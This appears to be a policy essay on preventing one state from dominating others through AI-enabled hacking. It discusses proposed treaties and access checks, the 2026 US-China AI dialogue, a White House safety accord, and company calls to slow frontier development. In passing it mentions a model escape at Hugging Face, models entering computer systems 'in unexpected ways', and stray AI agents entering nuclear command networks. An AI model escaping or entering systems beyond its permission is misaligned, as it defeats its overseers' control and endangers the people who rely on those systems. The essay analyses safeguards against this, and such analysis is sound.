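| A promise not to interfere with nuclear command systems | Disarming a rival by cyberattack, or a break-in that looks like an attempt to do so | The nuclear powers, perhaps starting with the United States, China and Russia | A state could hide its access |
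| Sharing defensive tools | Coercing other states through hacking | The leading state and its AI companies | The leader gives up part of its advantage |
| Outside inspection | Secretly developing a dangerous system | Companies, armed forces and intelligence services | Secret agencies would resist |
| Checks on exclusive access | A small group using the system by itself | The government or company that holds the system | They would not stop a united government |

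A promise to stay out of one another's nuclear command networks would be narrow enough to let states keep spying in other ways. Each state could look for intruders in its own networks, so enforcement would not depend entirely on foreign inspections. But a state that found an intruder might not know who had sent it. The promise would therefore need a rule for accidents, such as a duty for each state to warn the other side at once if one of its own AI agents entered a forbidden network. It would also need to say which systems count as nuclear command, since some satellites and communication links carry both nuclear and ordinary military messages.

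This would close only one route to disarming a rival, since a state could keep the promise and still use AI to find missile launchers. But the promise would also help the leader, because nobody wants a stray agent or a mistaken warning to start a nuclear war.

Shared defensive tools would make a lead in hacking less useful. A government could go further than Anthropic did with Project Glasswing by helping poorer countries fix the software in their hospitals and power grids. It could do this without giving them the AI model, by searching for the flaws itself and sharing only the fixes.

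The leader would also be protecting its rivals, and might lose access that its own spies were using. Bessent argues that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models is for American laboratories to keep their lead. A government that agreed with him would probably share tools with its allies first and leave China and Russia to defend themselves.

Inspection would help most if it covered intelligence agencies and the armed forces, but they would resist it most. A legislature could begin with its own inspectors with security clearance, who could ask what a secret system can do, who has used it and on what targets. This would not reassure foreign governments much, because they could not see the results, but an agency would find it harder to hide a project from the rest of its own government.

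Checks on exclusive access could also begin without a treaty. A government might require officials from two separate agencies to approve each use of a powerful hacking model, and keep records that neither agency could change alone. It could buy models from more than one company so that no single supplier could deny it access or build a secret loyalty into all its models. These checks would make a coup harder, but if the president, the agencies and the legislature all wanted to dominate other countries, they could approve every operation without breaking the rules.

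The promise about nuclear command and the checks on access are probably the easiest to start with, because they would also protect the people who would have to accept them. Neither would remove a state's lead in finding submarines or launchers. The best defence against such a lead is still a rival's ability to hide its weapons, which treaties could support by limiting how many sensors a state places near another's submarine patrol areas.

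### The talks between Washington and Beijing

In late September 2026, the United States and China announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments as saying that the dialogue will cover "risks and benefits". The American statement calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" because President Donald Trump dislikes the term AI and uses "super intelligence" for the technology in general. The dialogue could therefore cover narrow systems too.

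The announcement left the hardest questions open. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the investor Stephen Wu, who asked what would count as an incident and who would be at each end of the line. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need a domestic system requiring companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to tell each other about.

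Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, would include deliberate attacks with AI as well as accidents. She thinks news of any incident affecting nuclear command should reach both leaders quickly. Quick notice could stop a mistaken break-in from becoming a war, but a state that broke in on purpose could use the same line to claim it was an accident.

Trump and Chinese president Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination on safety and for AI to remain under human control. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that, according to the Chinese account, both sides promised more cooperation, but that they announced no major breakthrough.

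Bessent gave a more specific account the next day. According to AsiaOne, he said the two leaders had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement. This goes beyond the November 2024 understanding between President Joe Biden and Xi that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Bessent mentioned other safeguards but did not explain how either side would check that the other was complying.

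An agreement requiring human involvement in attacks would do little to prevent one state from dominating the others. A government could disarm its rival without breaking the agreement, because people would choose the targets and order the attack. The agreement might still reduce the danger of an unintended war.

Competition continued alongside the talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on Chinese use of advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. At the summit, Trump opposed global rules that he thought could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Kyle Chan, a Brookings researcher, told The Straits Times before the meeting that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Chan thought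 confidence in the American lead made Trump more willing to talk. That confidence could also make Trump less willing to accept meaningful limits.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the companies committed to internal controls, outside audits and board oversight, and the White House was considering whether to give these commitments legal force. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as pressing ahead, being optimistic and having the companies police themselves.

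The following week, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reports that Bessent and Vice President JD Vance would also be members. Clayton oversees American intelligence agencies, which are among the most likely to hold a secret narrow lead. He may be well placed to understand the danger, but he is not an independent check on those agencies.

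Officials met the companies again on 3 December and agreed on a schedule. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company is to form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by the end of December. By 31 January 2027, the companies must have minimum standards for internal controls and will aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, adds that they promised to publish a timetable for controls in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity.

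These controls are meant to stop models from entering computer systems "in unexpected ways". They could prevent another escape like the one at Hugging Face, but they would not stop an intelligence agency from deliberately using a model to enter a foreign system. An auditor might notice that a company had built an unusually powerful hacking model for its own executives, but the published commitments do not mention auditors examining what the government did with a copy of it.

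The December meeting also touched on cryptography, where one state might gain a secret advantage. Officials and companies repeated the government's assessment that recent AI discoveries in the field "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". This may reassure banks and other users of encryption, but it does not rule out a threat to a few important targets, and other governments have few ways to check the assessment.

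### The companies' calls to slow down

The calls for a slower pace came from the heads of AI companies. On 12 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Sputnik reports that Elon Musk also supported slowing down, while Trump said the United States could not let China take the lead.

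Development continued, and by December OpenAI had built GPT-6.2 Astra. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had promised to stop building models, so this does not show that they abandoned their promises. But the first step does not require any company to delay a model.

A general slowdown would give software owners more time to fix their software and governments more time to negotiate. It might not reduce one country's lead over another if both slowed equally, and it could leave specialised military projects untouched. Amodei supports a slower pace, but he earlier hoped that democracies would gain a lasting lead, so his support does not mean he objects to one group of countries being far ahead.

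The evaluators could matter more for this scenario than the slowdown. With full access inside a company, they might learn about a powerful model months before the public, and notice if only a few executives could use it. They would need permission to warn someone outside the company. They would also need to know whether an army or intelligence service had taken a copy, and a government that wanted to keep its advantage secret could forbid the company to tell them.
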